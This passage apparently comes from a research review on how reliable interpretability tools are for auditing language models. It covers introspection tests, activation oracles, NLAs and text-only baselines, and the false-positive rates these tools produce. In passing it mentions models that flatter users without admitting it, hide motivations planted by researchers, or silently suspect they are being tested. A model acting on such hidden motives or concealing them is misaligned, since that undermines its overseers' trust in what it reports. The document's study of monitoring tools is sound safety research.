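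At least five other groups soon studied the question. According to Ferrara's survey, models detect that an injection happened far more reliably than they identify the concept. One study found that injections also make models more likely to answer "yes". Sham trials cannot reveal this, because they contain no injection. Suppose an injection makes a model answer "yes" to 30% of questions on any topic, and the model always answers "no" without one. The test would show a TPR of 30% and an FPR of 0%, even though the model had noticed nothing. To catch this, a tester could inject a concept and ask an unrelated question whose correct answer is "no". Singh and colleagues raised a different doubt when they found that the models they tested could not reliably tell a change to their activations from a manipulation of their input.

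Ferrara's own benchmark, from August 2026, found no such ability in eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. It takes ordinary benchmark questions, alters one internal part of the model, such as an attention head or a feature, and asks the model whether its computation changed. Across 11,216 pairs of altered and matching sham runs, the AUC was 0.5007, and a statistical test put the advantage over chance below 0.15 percentage points of AUC.

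That limit is surprisingly tight, because this many pairs would give a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points if the scores were independent and had no ties. One likely explanation is that the models usually gave the same answer whether or not anything had changed. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct never varied its yes-or-no answer, but its stated confidence separated altered runs from sham runs with an AUC of 0.647.

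As a positive control, Ferrara tested a model fine-tuned to report such changes. It judged all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs correctly, on directions that were not in its training data. Ferrara gives its sensitivity as

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) = 5.15,

where H is the hit rate (the TPR), F is the false-alarm rate (the FPR), and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Perfect scores would make d′ infinite. A common correction replaces 100% and 0% with 99.5% and 0.5% when there are 100 trials of each kind, which gives exactly 5.15. The figure is therefore the highest that a test of this size could produce.

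The activations also contained information about the changes. In two of the models, a linear probe could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A tool that reads activations might therefore detect changes that the model fails to report when asked. Ferrara leaves open whether larger or closed models can report such changes themselves.

### Could a reader do as well from the text alone?

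Blind baselines showed how much of a membership test's success came from the text. The equivalent for a tool that describes activations is a reader that sees the transcript but not the activations. Denamganaï argues that a tool with access to activations can outperform this reader only on questions the transcript doesn't settle.

Activation oracles often fail this comparison. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, tested publicly released oracles for the Qwen3 models. Many answers were too vague to be wrong, and when questions required specifics, the oracles gave confident but made-up answers. Some apparent successes came from what Jakkli and colleagues call text inversion. Training teaches an oracle to predict nearby tokens, so it can infer roughly what the text was and answer from that. An oracle is also a capable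 language model, so it can sometimes answer from general knowledge without using the activations.

Jakkli and colleagues designed three tasks on which text inversion could not help. The oracles had to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, recognize when a model had changed its answer to please the user without admitting it, and work out what information was missing from a logic puzzle. They performed at or near chance on all three, and on the arithmetic task they gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. They did better on tasks close to their training, such as detecting a subtle push to the activations before it affected the text. Jakkli and colleagues recommend also running the oracle without activations in every evaluation.

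Bauer and colleagues attribute much of the near-chance performance to the threshold. The Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, so they raise few false alarms but also detect little. On one test for answers that flatter the user, an oracle had an accuracy of 50%, but its AUC, calculated from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", was 0.83. The oracle's scores therefore contained information that was lost at the default threshold. A user would still need cases with known answers to set a better threshold and measure its FPR.

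Asking the oracle several times can filter out some made-up answers. On a Taboo task, an oracle named the secret word correctly 46.6% of the time. Bauer and colleagues took ten samples per item and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. This kept 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those answers were correct. As a share of all items, wrong answers fell from 53% to about 1%, and correct ones fell from 47% to 18%. But agreement does not filter out habitual errors, such as the NLA's tendency to mention "book". Every item in this test also had a secret word, so the 94.3% does not show how often the samples would agree on a word when there was none.

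The wording of a question can also introduce errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that simple rewordings shifted their oracles' scores by up to 10%. In one case, a model had been asked about bypassing electronic locks, and an oracle explained the model's behaviour with an invented story about making a brand name memorable. The researchers consider such errors harder to interpret than an NLA's, because the question suggests what to make up. If someone asks an oracle whether a model thinks the user is Russian, a "yes" could be a guess, so an unprompted description that mentions Russian is stronger evidence.

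For NLAs, the comparison depends partly on who reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to identify the age group of a blog's author, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. It was more accurate when given NLA readings of its own activations than when given the text, for almost all of the 32 phrasings tested. Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B. The readings therefore brought out knowledge that Qwen3-8B could not state, but an auditor might learn as much by showing the text to a stronger model.

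The evidence for reading activations is weaker for questions about what a model would have done under other conditions. Bazzani and Mossing cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several such tools, including NLAs, were no better than a reader of the transcript at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour. Bauer and colleagues trained a model on text instead of activations and found that it performed about as well as an oracle, but they ran the comparison only once and do not consider it strong evidence. They point out that an oracle could still help find out whether a particular activation contains some information, even if it were no better than a text-only reader for monitoring.

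Another control keeps the visible tokens the same and changes the context before them. Bauer and colleagues include such a test in their benchmark. If an oracle's answers stay the same, they probably come from the visible tokens.

### Leads or measurements?

The main defence of these tools is that auditors use them to find leads, which they then check in other ways. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The language appeared in NLA readings long before the model used it, which suggested that the model had wrongly classified the user as a native speaker. The researchers then searched the training data and found English translations of prompts paired with responses in the original language. The search didn't depend on the NLA being right, so a false lead would only have wasted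 some of their time.

The reviewer who wrote the public review of the global workspace paper has a similar view of the Jacobian lens. The reviewer expects "many false positives", either from the method or from people misreading the results, and asks for data on the false-positive rate. The reviewer also suspects that monitoring for hidden deception with the lens would produce many false alarms, and would not be surprised if it didn't help in a given investigation. But the reviewer thinks no existing interpretability technique is reliable enough to avoid these problems, and that the lens is useful enough and takes few enough resources to try on Gemini.

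Models with planted behaviours are the best evidence for this defence. When an agent finds a motivation that researchers hid, the researchers can verify that the finding is real. But these models may be unusually easy to read. In *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, the reviewer suspects that fine-tuning on a narrow subject makes a model represent that subject nearly all the time. Models with planted behaviours also provide only positives, as the auditing game does.

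Case studies normally describe leads that proved correct, so they don't show how many others proved wrong. Researchers could log every lead before checking it, or have auditors investigate a mixture of clean and altered models without telling them which is which. Either method would show how often the tools mislead auditors who follow the recommended practice of checking their leads.

The checks also need to be independent of the tool. The reviewer was not confident in the answer keys for some tests of auditing agents, because they rested on NLA findings. The reviewer counts the similar results from the lens and NLAs on test awareness as some corroboration, but notes that both methods rely on how a model represents its vocabulary, so they could make the same mistake. The training-data search in the language-switching case is stronger evidence because it doesn't rely on those representations.

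There is no equivalent of the training-data search for unspoken test awareness. The announcement's 26% is used as an estimate of how often the model suspects a test, and readers cannot interpret that estimate without its error rate. The burden of false alarms also depends on how many transcripts an auditor examines. If a tool wrongly flags 1% of readings, as in the fabrication test, and an auditor takes 50 readings of each transcript, the auditor can expect an average of 0.5 false leads when investigating one strange transcript and 500 when screening 1,000 harmless ones.
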